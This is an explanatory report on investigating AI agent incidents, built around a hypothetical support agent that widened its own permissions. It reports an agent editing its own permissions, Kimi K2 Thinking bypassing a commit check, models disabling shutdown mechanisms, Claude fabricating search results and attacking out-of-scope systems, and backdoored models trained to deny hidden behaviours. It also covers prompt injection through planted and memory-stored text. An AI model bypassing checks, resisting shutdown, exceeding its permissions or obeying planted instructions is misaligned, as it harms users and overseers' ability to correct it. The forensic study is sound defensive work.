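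Even when everything has been preserved, repeating a request may not reproduce the agent's action. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. The sequence of tool calls and the agent's notes also varied across their runs, although file locations and formats stayed the same. Runs differ because the model's output is partly random, its input varies slightly, and outside services return different answers.

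A replay that doesn't reproduce the change is weak evidence that the agent didn't make it. An agent that widens its permissions in one run out of ten has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of leaving the file unchanged in every one of 20 replays.

### When planted text prompts the change

If the customer's message at 02:19 contained text written to look like an instruction from the retailer, and the agent widened its permissions as a result, the file's metadata, the audit entry and the tool call would look exactly the same as if the agent had decided on the edit itself. The difference would be in the text the model received beforehand.

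The most useful record is therefore a full copy of the model's input. If the retailer didn't keep one, the engineer can look for pieces of the input in the transcript, which contains incoming messages and the results of tool calls. OpenClaw also saves attachments in a separate folder and records their location in the transcript. If the text came from a web page, the version the agent's tool returned that night is better evidence than the current page, which may have changed.

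Planted text can also take effect later. The agent may save it in a memory file on Friday and act on it on Tuesday, in a conversation with a customer who had no part in planting it. In Tuesday's transcript, the change would look like self-modification or a response to that customer. To trace the change, the engineer would need Friday's transcript, older copies of the memory file and the message or document that the text came from. A summary can also hide the source if it repeats the instruction without attribution.

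Such text shows that the agent received a suspicious instruction, but the agent may have made the edit for another reason. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest reconstructing the path from the recorded input and replaying it against the parts of the system that the investigator can reach. This tests why the model chose the action. The investigator must separately establish who planted the text, because the sender's account may have been stolen. If the evidence supports both that the text prompted the edit and that an outsider planted it, the engineer should report those findings and state that the agent's own tool made the change.

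### How well automated methods find the cause

An agent that works all night can leave hundreds of steps to read, so several research groups have used language models to read the record of a failed run and identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. These tests use failed tasks, such as questions answered wrongly, rather than altered permissions. But the problem is similar, because the faulty step may come long before the visible result.

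Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first large test, called Who&When, from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Their definition of a cause compares a run τ with a corrected version. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run as it would have gone with a correct action at step t. Step t is a decisive error if

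Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these steps in 184 failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

Averaged over all conditions, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. The model identified the agent more accurately when shown the whole record, and the step more accurately when shown one step at a time. Accuracy on the exact step fell to almost zero for the longest records (93 to 130 steps).

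Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to find the step that caused an agent's run to fail. To get enough examples, they corrected steps in failed runs until the runs succeeded, and inserted errors into successful runs. In one case, an agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2. A general model attributed the failure to a programming error at step 6, while AgenTracer's model traced it to the download.

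*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that later general models also do much better than those of 2025. The table gives the best result in each column on Who&When. Short runs have at most 10 steps.

| Reader | Short runs, right agent | Short runs, right step | Long runs, right agent | Long runs, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
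| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, three methods | 51% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| AgenTracer | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| Five later models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 67% | 52% | 82% | 39% |

The GPT-4o and AgenTracer rows are for readers who did not have the correct answer to the original task, which is closer to an investigator's position. The percentages in the last row imply only about 28 long runs, so 39% is compatible with a true rate from about a quarter to almost 60%. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of small open models. For one model with 7 billion weights, this method found the right step in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best way of asking the model. Some models apparently contain more of the relevant information than they put in their answers.

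*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) is a harder test that contains 1,140 failed runs, with an average of 156 steps. Typically, 48 more steps followed the original error. The paper's own method first picks out suspicious steps, then checks whether the error was already in the earlier instructions behind them. With one fixed model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It named the right role, such as planner or checker, in 51.1% of runs, compared with 40.3% for always naming the most common role in each group of runs.

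People also disagree about the cause. When two annotators independently reviewed the same run in LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides complete runs that a reader can replay, and its annotators agreed more often. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

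Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, since one expert might blame a bad plan and another the later check that failed to catch it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore records what share of its experts blamed each step, instead of requiring a single answer. A method can also score well simply because the labelled errors tend to occur at certain positions in a run, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares each score with that of a guess based on position alone.

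The amount of detail the harness records may matter more than which model reads it. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated artificial runs in which one component chose the wrong record early on and a later component updated it without any error. Given the complete trace, five models found the original step in 34% to 97% of cases. When the trace contained only general information, such as the type, order and status of each event, they still detected almost every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. Removing only the content of the decisions from the complete trace reduced that rate to zero for every model. At the retailer, a log entry that contains only "tool call, successful" would likewise prevent any reader from finding where the error began.

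Zhu and Pu also created pairs of runs with different origins whose visible records were identical, so the only justified answer was that nobody could tell. Telling the models to check the evidence before answering reduced unsupported answers from three of them by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points, but the other two still named a single origin every time.

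## Testing why a model made a change

Suppose the engineer traces the change in the permissions file back through the harness to a tool call that the retailer's own model requested. The engineer then knows that the model made the change, but not why. The model may have misread what the agent was allowed to do. It may have followed an instruction, such as the note in its memory about clearing refunds without approval. Or it may have understood that the retailer would object and made the change anyway.

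The right fix depends on why the model made the change. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was only trying to speed up a slow program, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape the monitoring, it would probably look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive measures.

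The post calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. An agent that trusted a bad note would have made a mistake in this sense.

Words like "knew" need care because a model may not have one coherent set of beliefs. One part of the network could drive an action while another represents it as wrong. The post therefore treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

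### Replaying the night with one thing changed

Because a model's output varies from run to run, investigators replay the situation many times:

1. Read the model's reasoning and list the possible explanations. The reasoning can be incomplete or misleading and still suggest what to test.
2. Restore the situation as it was just before the action, run it repeatedly, and count how often the action recurs.
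3. Change one feature and run it as many times again.
4. Compare the two rates.

Suppose the retailer's agent widens its permissions in 24 of 40 unaltered replays, 23 of 40 without the refund backlog, and 3 of 40 without the memory note. The note then explains most of the behaviour, and the backlog explains hardly any. The engineer could next restore the note and add a sentence stating that only administrators may change permissions. If the agent stops widening its permissions, it had probably misjudged its authority.

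*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, said that a function called with 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The model made this error in 26 of 30 replays. When the investigating program renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled the model. A full investigation runs 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2.

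Replaying an agent's night of work is much harder than replaying a single question. According to the Alignment Forum post, it requires at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system. The retailer would also need the same model and settings. Even then, the agent may have used live services that have since changed, or that nobody wants to use again. The engineer can't issue real refunds 40 times, for example. Another language model can invent plausible replies from those services, but the replay is then only an approximation.

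Changing exactly one thing is also harder than it sounds. The post lists three common errors, and each could easily happen at the retailer:

- **Two causes can stand in for each other.** If either the note or an angry customer is enough to trigger the edit, removing one has no visible effect.
- **The change may be incomplete.** The engineer deletes the note, but a summary earlier in the conversation repeats it.
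- **The change may have side effects.** Deleting a customer's message also removes the only mention of a deadline.

Testing many combinations of features helps with the first problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built test environments with 12 features that it can vary independently, and it uses statistics to estimate how much each one affects the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Six of the features should affect that rate if the model is pursuing goals such as self-preservation.

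Where a replay starts also matters. Anthropic replayed parts of a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When it came three steps earlier, the model stopped in only 40%. So if the retailer's agent ignored an old instruction not to change its permissions, it could have been continuing its recent work more than defying the instruction.

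### Why Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut

*Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper behind the post, applies the method to six situations where models do something worrying. One involves Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The researchers asked the model to set up a type checker, a program that looks for inconsistent uses of data in code, so that it would run before every commit (a saved change to the project). The model then had to add one small file and commit it. The existing code was full of type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could fix all the errors first, or it could go against the instructions and find a way around the check. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs.

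The model's reasoning suggested a motive. It often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers turned this into predictions:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it takes the shortcut less often | Confirmed: the rate fell smoothly |
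| It mistakenly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the same situation in the third person, it sometimes advises against fixing them | It never did |
| It knows that the user would disapprove | It tries to hide the shortcut | No sign of this |

The first two results are good evidence that the shortcut was not a simple misunderstanding. If the model had thought the errors were not its responsibility, it should have said so at least sometimes when asked about someone else's work. A model that misread the instructions would also have no obvious reason to misread them less often when there were fewer errors.

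For the third test, the researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. A model that was hiding its workarounds should choose the narrow review more often after using one than after honest work, but Kimi K2 Thinking never showed this pattern. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong.

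The researchers had good reason to hedge. The model may have suspected a test, or it may not have understood that a narrow review would hide anything. The researchers may also have designed the choice badly. Or the model may have known the action was wrong but been unwilling to cover it up, like someone who knowingly parks illegally in plain view.

Having few workarounds to examine could add to the problem. At a rate of 13%, a hundred runs produce only about 13. If the model tried to hide one workaround in ten, there would be a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of seeing no attempt. The Alignment Forum post recommends changing one's mind very little when a prediction like this fails, unless a control experiment has shown that the test can detect concealment.

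### Alarming actions with ordinary explanations

The post also collects ten cases in which investigators found a benign explanation for model behaviour that had looked bad. One is close to the retailer's problem. Models solving mathematics problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, even when told to allow the shutdown. They had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. The behaviour had looked like self-preservation, but it disappeared once the researchers stated that permitting the shutdown took priority.

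In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted false, damaging claims about its developer, Anthropic, in the real ones. Anthropic's investigation found that the model took the planted text for a prompt injection attack, which it had been trained to ignore. Few investigators would have considered this explanation at first, and the obvious guess is that the model was protecting the company.

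These cases show that benign explanations are worth checking, but the post selected them to make that point, so they can't be used to estimate how common benign explanations are. Anthropic has also found leading models taking harmful actions in test scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, though it has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail.

### Asking the model

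The engineer could ask the agent why it changed the file. Asking takes little effort and may suggest something new to test, but there are several reasons not to rely on the answer.

Anthropic's first report on the cybersecurity exercise, in July 2026, said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had said. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the exercise's tool outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems, while the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning during the exercise for about 1%.

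Edited replays also weakened the explanation that the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic added evidence at one point that the systems were real, the share of replays in which the model's reasoning allowed that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If that belief had been driving the actions, they should have become rarer. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading its malicious software by the original route.

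The answers also changed with the way Anthropic asked. The model ordinarily admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but this rose to 27% when Anthropic promised that the operators would not read the reply. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic then asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time.

A model may have no special knowledge of what causes its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour from the same data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no sign that a model could use private information about itself. An AI investigator did no better when given three kinds of tool that translate a model's internal signals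 into words or concepts. The tools often picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that the feature caused the behaviour.

A model's denial is even weaker evidence if somebody has trained it to deny. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The models do not admit to any of these behaviours when asked directly.

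### Can a model tell that something changed it?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can at least notice that someone has interfered with it. Lindsey added the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's signals while it was running, then asked whether it noticed anything. The model sometimes did, and named the concept correctly.

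The model detected injected thoughts about 20% of the time, according to VentureBeat. It often missed weak ones, and strong ones took over its answers. Some variants trained only to be helpful reported injected thoughts when there were none. Lindsey warned against believing everything a model says about itself.

Later work suggests that these reports depend heavily on the question. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed when the researchers used multiple-choice questions or reworded the yes-or-no question. The same model could sort injections into four levels of strength with 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied any injection in its written answers, although its internal signals showed that it had detected one. Giving the model an accurate explanation of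 how such introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false positives by only 0.6%.

A disturbed model might also just say yes more often. *Introspection or entropy?* therefore counts a success only if the model reports an injection and then names the right concept. It compares how often this happens with how often the model says yes without an injection.

These experiments briefly altered a model's signals but did not change its weights. The evidence on retraining is a little more encouraging. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad data can make it misbehave much more broadly, which Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, and others call emergent misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 rated themselves as more harmful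 after such training and less harmful after corrective training, without seeing examples of their own answers. Their ratings matched their actual harmfulness fairly closely, with rank correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

The retailer could use this as a simple alarm and ask its agent the same questions about itself every week. But it can't work out the false-alarm rate for one model from a correlation across models, and the models may have learned to describe themselves as harmful when they learned the harmful behaviour, without inspecting themselves at all. A changed answer would be a reason to compare the weights with the approved copy.

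### How strong a case can become

*Model Incrimination* describes finding a model's motives as a tractable empirical problem, and reports that reading the model's reasoning and changing its environment are already highly effective. Since nobody can look up the true motive, its standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. Several weak results can add up to a strong case if they don't share the same flaw. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* adds that a weaker investigator can learn a lot about a stronger model through such experiments, because the investigator controls the situations the model faces.

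The same post also cautions that "behavior underdetermines motivation", since many motives fit the same action, including some that no human would have. A capable model that meant harm would probably act where it had a plausible excuse. The method also needs readable reasoning to suggest hypotheses, and could lose its best source of them if future models reason less openly. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) that many studies that describe models in human terms are not yet solid enough to support critical safety decisions.

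Both views seem right, but about different questions. Replays are good at showing which features of a situation make an action more or less likely, and that may be all the retailer needs to prevent a repeat. Concluding that the model understood it was doing something forbidden requires a further inference, and the Kimi case shows how limited the evidence for that inference can be.

The post proposes testing how well investigators make that inference by giving them two models that do the same bad thing for different reasons. The researchers tried a rough version with a payment task. They instructed one model to secretly send money to an address one letter away from a friend's. The other model was honestly trying to pay the friend back, but they had edited its records so that the wrong address appeared everywhere. Both transfers went to the same account, and a useful forensic report would have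 to incriminate the first model and clear the second.

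## Weighing the rival explanations

By this stage the retailer's engineer might have a valid edit in the permissions file, a tool call that matches it and a batch of replays. None of these is enough on its own to identify the cause. To combine them, the engineer has to estimate how much more probable each one is under one explanation than under another.

The answer is a likelihood ratio. For evidence E and two rival explanations H₁ and H₂,

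LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Here P(E | H₁) is the probability of finding E if H₁ is true. A ratio of 10 favours H₁, a ratio of 0.1 favours H₂ equally strongly, and a ratio of 1 gives no reason to prefer either, however suspicious the evidence looks. The ratio updates the odds between the two explanations:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose the initial odds of a fault rather than an intrusion are 3 to 1. If the engineer then finds evidence that is 60 times as probable after an intrusion as after a fault, the odds become 3 × 1/60, or 1 to 20. To decide whether an AI system caused an incident, Schneider and Breitinger similarly suggested comparing how likely the suspect system and other models were to make the observed decisions.

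### The widened permissions in numbers

Suppose the engineer has ruled out the maintenance job and everyone who had a password. Four explanations remain: the agent changed the file unprompted, planted text led it to change the file, an outsider edited the file, or a fault altered it. The figures in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured most of them, and another engineer might reasonably choose different ones.

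| Explanation | Prior | Valid edit that widens permissions | Matching tool call in an independent record | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, unprompted | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1425 | 71% |
| Agent, steered by planted text | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 28% |
| Outsider | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.6% |
| Fault | 0.30 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0000006 | Almost zero |

The third column gives the probability that a change from each source would be a valid edit that widens permissions. An agent acting unprompted might change many other settings, so it gets 0.3. Someone who breaks in or plants text is more likely to want wider permissions. A random fault would hardly ever produce a valid new permission, and the engineer has found no old default that a software bug could have restored.

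The fourth column concerns a record that neither the agent nor the outsider could alter. If the agent made the edit, the record should contain a matching call, though entries are occasionally lost. If something else changed the file, a matching call would appear only by coincidence.

Multiplying along each row gives the product, and dividing each product by their sum (about 0.2007) gives the posterior. The odds formula gives the same result for any pair. The prior odds favor the unprompted agent over the outsider by 5 to 1. The valid edit halves those odds to 2.5 to 1, and the tool call multiplies them by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5, to about 119 to 1.

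If the outsider had taken over the machine that keeps the record, they could have inserted a fake tool call, and the probability of a matching call under that explanation might be 0.5 instead of 0.02.

| Explanation | Outsider couldn't alter the record | Outsider could have forged the record |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, unprompted | 71% | 62% |
| Agent, steered by planted text | 28% | 25% |
| Outsider | 0.6% | 13% |
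| Fault | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The log entry is identical in both cases, but its likelihood ratio between the agent and the outsider drops from 47.5 to 1.9.

### What the figures settle

The engineer can dismiss the fault explanation. A prior of 0.30 was generous given the measured fault rates, but even a prior of 0.90 would leave the probability of a fault below 0.01%. Whether the engineer can also dismiss the outsider explanation depends on who could write to the record.

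The tool call is equally probable whether the agent acted unprompted or was steered by planted text, so it doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. The valid edit slightly favours planted text. The unprompted agent ends up more probable only because its prior was five times as high. If the engineer had given each explanation a prior of 0.30, the result would have been 33% for the unprompted agent and 66% for planted text.

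To separate these explanations, the engineer needs evidence about what the model had read. Suppose a complete record of its input contains a customer's message telling it to widen its permissions. If the probability of finding such a message is 0.9 when planted text steered the agent and 0.02 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 45. The odds then move from 2.5 to 1 for the unprompted agent to 18 to 1 for planted text. Finding no such message in a complete record would be fairly strong evidence that the agent acted unprompted, with a ratio of 9.8. If only a summary of the conversation survives, the absence of such a message is much weaker evidence.

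The calculation can only divide the probability among the explanations on the list. Suppose the engineer was wrong to clear the administrators, and one of them had asked the agent to widen its permissions. If this explanation gets the same three figures as planted text, the priors add up to 1.1, which doesn't matter because only their proportions count. The probability that the agent acted unprompted falls to 55%, while planted text and the administrator's request get 22% each.

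Replays can supply some of the numbers, such as how often the agent edits the file without any planted text. There is rarely good data on how often a particular company is broken into, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of figures and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them. Here, investigators could still rule out a fault, but they couldn't conclude that the agent acted unprompted.

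### Counting one source once

Multiplying probabilities along a row assumes that, under each explanation, finding one piece of evidence doesn't change the probability of finding the next. When it does, the second factor should be the probability of E₂ given both the explanation and E₁.

Suppose the harness writes the tool call to a transcript, a runtime log and a usage summary, all on a server that the outsider controlled. Each record alone might have a ratio of 1.9 in favour of the agent. The combined ratio is still close to 1.9, rather than the 6.9 from multiplying all three, because an intruder who forged the transcript would probably have forged the other two records to match. Once the engineer has seen the transcript, the other records are nearly certain under both explanations, so they add almost no evidence.

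Counting the same evidence twice causes a larger error when the evidence is stronger. If a second server receives a copy of the independent record, counting both would turn a ratio of 47.5 into more than 2,250. Similarly, three language models reading the same transcript don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. The refund service's connection log would be a better addition, since a different company writes it.

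### Findings that somebody else can check

A court or an insurer will also want to know whether the evidence has changed since the engineer collected it. A chain of custody is a written history of who held each item, when, and what they did with it. For a static file such as the weights, Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the usual routine of hashing it on collection, storing it where nobody can change it, and logging every transfer. Custody of parts that keep changing, such as an agent's memory, remains an open problem because a snapshot captures them at only one moment.

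The engineer should keep an untouched master copy and examine a working copy. This matters even more with an agent than with an ordinary disk, because replaying the agent may rewrite the memory and settings files under investigation. The American standards agency NIST recommends keeping both copies in its 2006 guide to forensic techniques, SP 800-86.

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012, covers identifying, collecting and preserving digital evidence. Under the standard, examiners should get the same result when they repeat a procedure with the same tools, and others should get it with different tools. For example, a second examiner who hashes the same disk image will get the same digest. Replays of an AI agent vary, so the engineer should report how often the behavior occurs and the number of runs. If the agent widens its permissions in 24 of 40 replays, the rate is 60%, with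 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%.

Neither guide was written with AI in mind, nor was ISO/IEC 27043, a 2015 standard on investigating incidents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) still treat all three as useful foundations, but point out that they don't describe weights, prompts or tool-call records in detail. The field also has no agreed evidentiary standard for AI systems and no clear vocabulary for uncertainty.

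Error rates also matter in court. Since *Daubert* (1993), American federal judges have considered whether anyone has tested a technique and how often it is wrong. Most of the error rates in the earlier sections come from the methods' own developers, who often tested them on artificial cases, so an opposing lawyer could easily question them. In England and Wales, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) confirmed that the common law, not procedure rules, determines whether expert evidence is admissible in criminal cases, but the committee thought expert reports should state which regulator, if any, covers the expert.

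Zhao and colleagues add a safeguard from financial auditing. Before reading any record, the investigator writes down the exact claim, the period it covers, which records would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. This makes it harder to pick the records that suit a favoured suspect.

### How certain is a record?

In 2002, Eoghan Casey, a digital forensics researcher, proposed a seven-step scale for how far an examiner can rely on digital evidence. The conditions below are paraphrased, and the examples are from the retailer's case.

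| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The evidence contradicts known facts | An entry records a login to a server that was switched off |
| C1 | The evidence is highly questionable | A transcript has missing entries |
| C2 | There is one source, with no protection against tampering | The harness's transcript alone |
| C3 | Sources are harder to tamper with, but there is too little evidence or an unexplained inconsistency | An anchored log disagrees with the file's dates |
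| C4 | A source is protected, or several independent unprotected sources agree | The transcript matches the refund service's log |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Two protected records of the edit differ by a few seconds |
| C6 | The evidence is tamperproof and beyond question | None; Casey knew of no such source |

Casey's scale grades how well the evidence supports a single statement, so the engineer should grade each finding separately. "The agent's tool wrote the line at 02:20" could reach C5 while the probabilities of an unprompted agent and planted text stayed at 71% and 28%. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example of the financial adviser's assistant, the firm's incident report likewise gives each claim its own level of confidence.

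An expert witness would normally report only the likelihood ratio and leave the priors to the court, because the priors depend on evidence outside the expert's field. The engineer might write that the tool call is about 50 times more probable if the agent made the edit than if an outsider did, provided the outsider couldn't write to the record. English judges have been wary of formal calculations that combine the ratio with priors. In *R v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal objected to asking jurors to work through Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds formula.

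### Caffrey and the malware that left no trace

In 2003 a jury in London acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a teenager accused of an attack that had disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. The attack had come from his computer, but his defence was that someone else had launched it with a trojan, a malicious program that gives an outsider control of a machine. The prosecution's examiner found no trace of one, and the defence replied that the trojan could have erased itself.

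The case shows that such a defence can succeed, though the jury gave no reasons and its verdict doesn't bind other courts. A likelihood ratio helps to explain why the defence can work. Suppose one in ten such trojans removes all its traces. A clean disk is then ten times more probable if there was no trojan, which is useful evidence for the prosecution but may not make a jury sure. If the defence specifies a trojan that always erases itself, a clean disk is equally probable either way, so the argument depends on how common such programs are, which can't be learned from the disk.

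A company could use a similar defence for an AI agent by arguing that planted text caused the harm and that an automatic summary later removed the text. If replays failed to reproduce the behaviour, the company could also say that the model never behaves that way without outside interference. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the variability of AI systems can provide this kind of plausible deniability. The best protection against such a defence is a record made elsewhere before the dispute began.

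Whether 71% is enough also depends on the standard of proof. Taken at face value, it would meet the test in a civil case, which is whether something is more likely than not, but it would fall far short in a criminal trial.

### Horizon and the faults that courts discounted

The Post Office cases involved the opposite error, blaming people for software faults. From 1999, British Post Office branches kept their accounts on a system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges that hundreds of sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted on false evidence caused by faults in Horizon.

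A shortfall in a Post Office branch's accounts could come from theft, a mistake at the counter, a software fault or a remote change. The Post Office long maintained that its Horizon accounting software was reliable and that nobody could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

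A shortfall in the accounts was weak evidence of theft, since a software fault could also produce one. It looked conclusive because prosecutors and courts treated faults and remote access as nearly impossible. A prior of zero is even worse, because multiplying it by any likelihood ratio still gives zero, so no evidence can raise it. An investigator who assumed that the retailer's agent could never edit its own permissions would make this mistake.

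Similar disputes continue over Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran on separate computers. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the program was faulty and relied on corrupted floppy disks (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The first Capture case was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

### The presumption that computers work

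Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer document in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repealing this rule in 1997. Courts now presume that the computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice explains that if a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof shifts to whoever relies on its output.

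That can be very hard without access to the system. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how people could make their case if they couldn't examine the system the evidence came from. A defendant may not even know there is something to dispute. Under *The Criminal Procedure Rules*, if one side gives notice of hearsay evidence and nobody objects, the court must treat it as admissible by agreement.

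When the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in 2025, it proposed covering evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as emails and text messages. An agent's transcript would contain both kinds of material, because it records a customer's message and also includes text and summaries that software generated. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, instead suggested three levels of scrutiny, with the strictest for complex probabilistic systems, and moving the burden of proof to the prosecution.

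Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment would have required the court to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable if a party reasonably challenged it. According to Parallel Parliament, she withdrew it in March 2026, after the government indicated that it would use procedure rules instead. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot quoted a minister's letter describing stricter approaches abroad, such as France's requirement that digital evidence be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

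*Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers involved, and discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. That concern is reasonable, since so many prosecutions now involve computer output. But the committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly in force since 5 October, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged and did not remove the presumption.

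American reform has also stalled. The proposed federal Rule 707 would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action on it. The committee has revised the text and plans to study it further.

### What the law requires companies to log and report

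Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, among other things. Related articles require companies to keep any logs they control for at least six months in most cases.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it set two new start dates:

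- **2 December 2027**, instead of 2 August 2026, for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028**, instead of 2 August 2027, for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, and less in some cases. A reasonable likelihood that their system was responsible is enough to require a report. Providers must also investigate, and before informing the authorities they must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule could prevent a company from restarting a server and losing the contents of its memory.

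It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and its general start date of 2 August 2026 appears not to have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the main rules for those start in 2027 and 2028, so it will probably have limited effect before then.

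The retailer's support agent would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would help its engineer. If the change had exposed customers' personal data, European data protection law would normally require the retailer to notify the regulator within 72 hours, which would create a record of the incident but not of its cause.

Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12, even where it applies, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. It doesn't require a second, independent writer, without which nobody can prove that a log is complete. It also doesn't explicitly require logs to include the model's full input or the exact arguments of each tool call.

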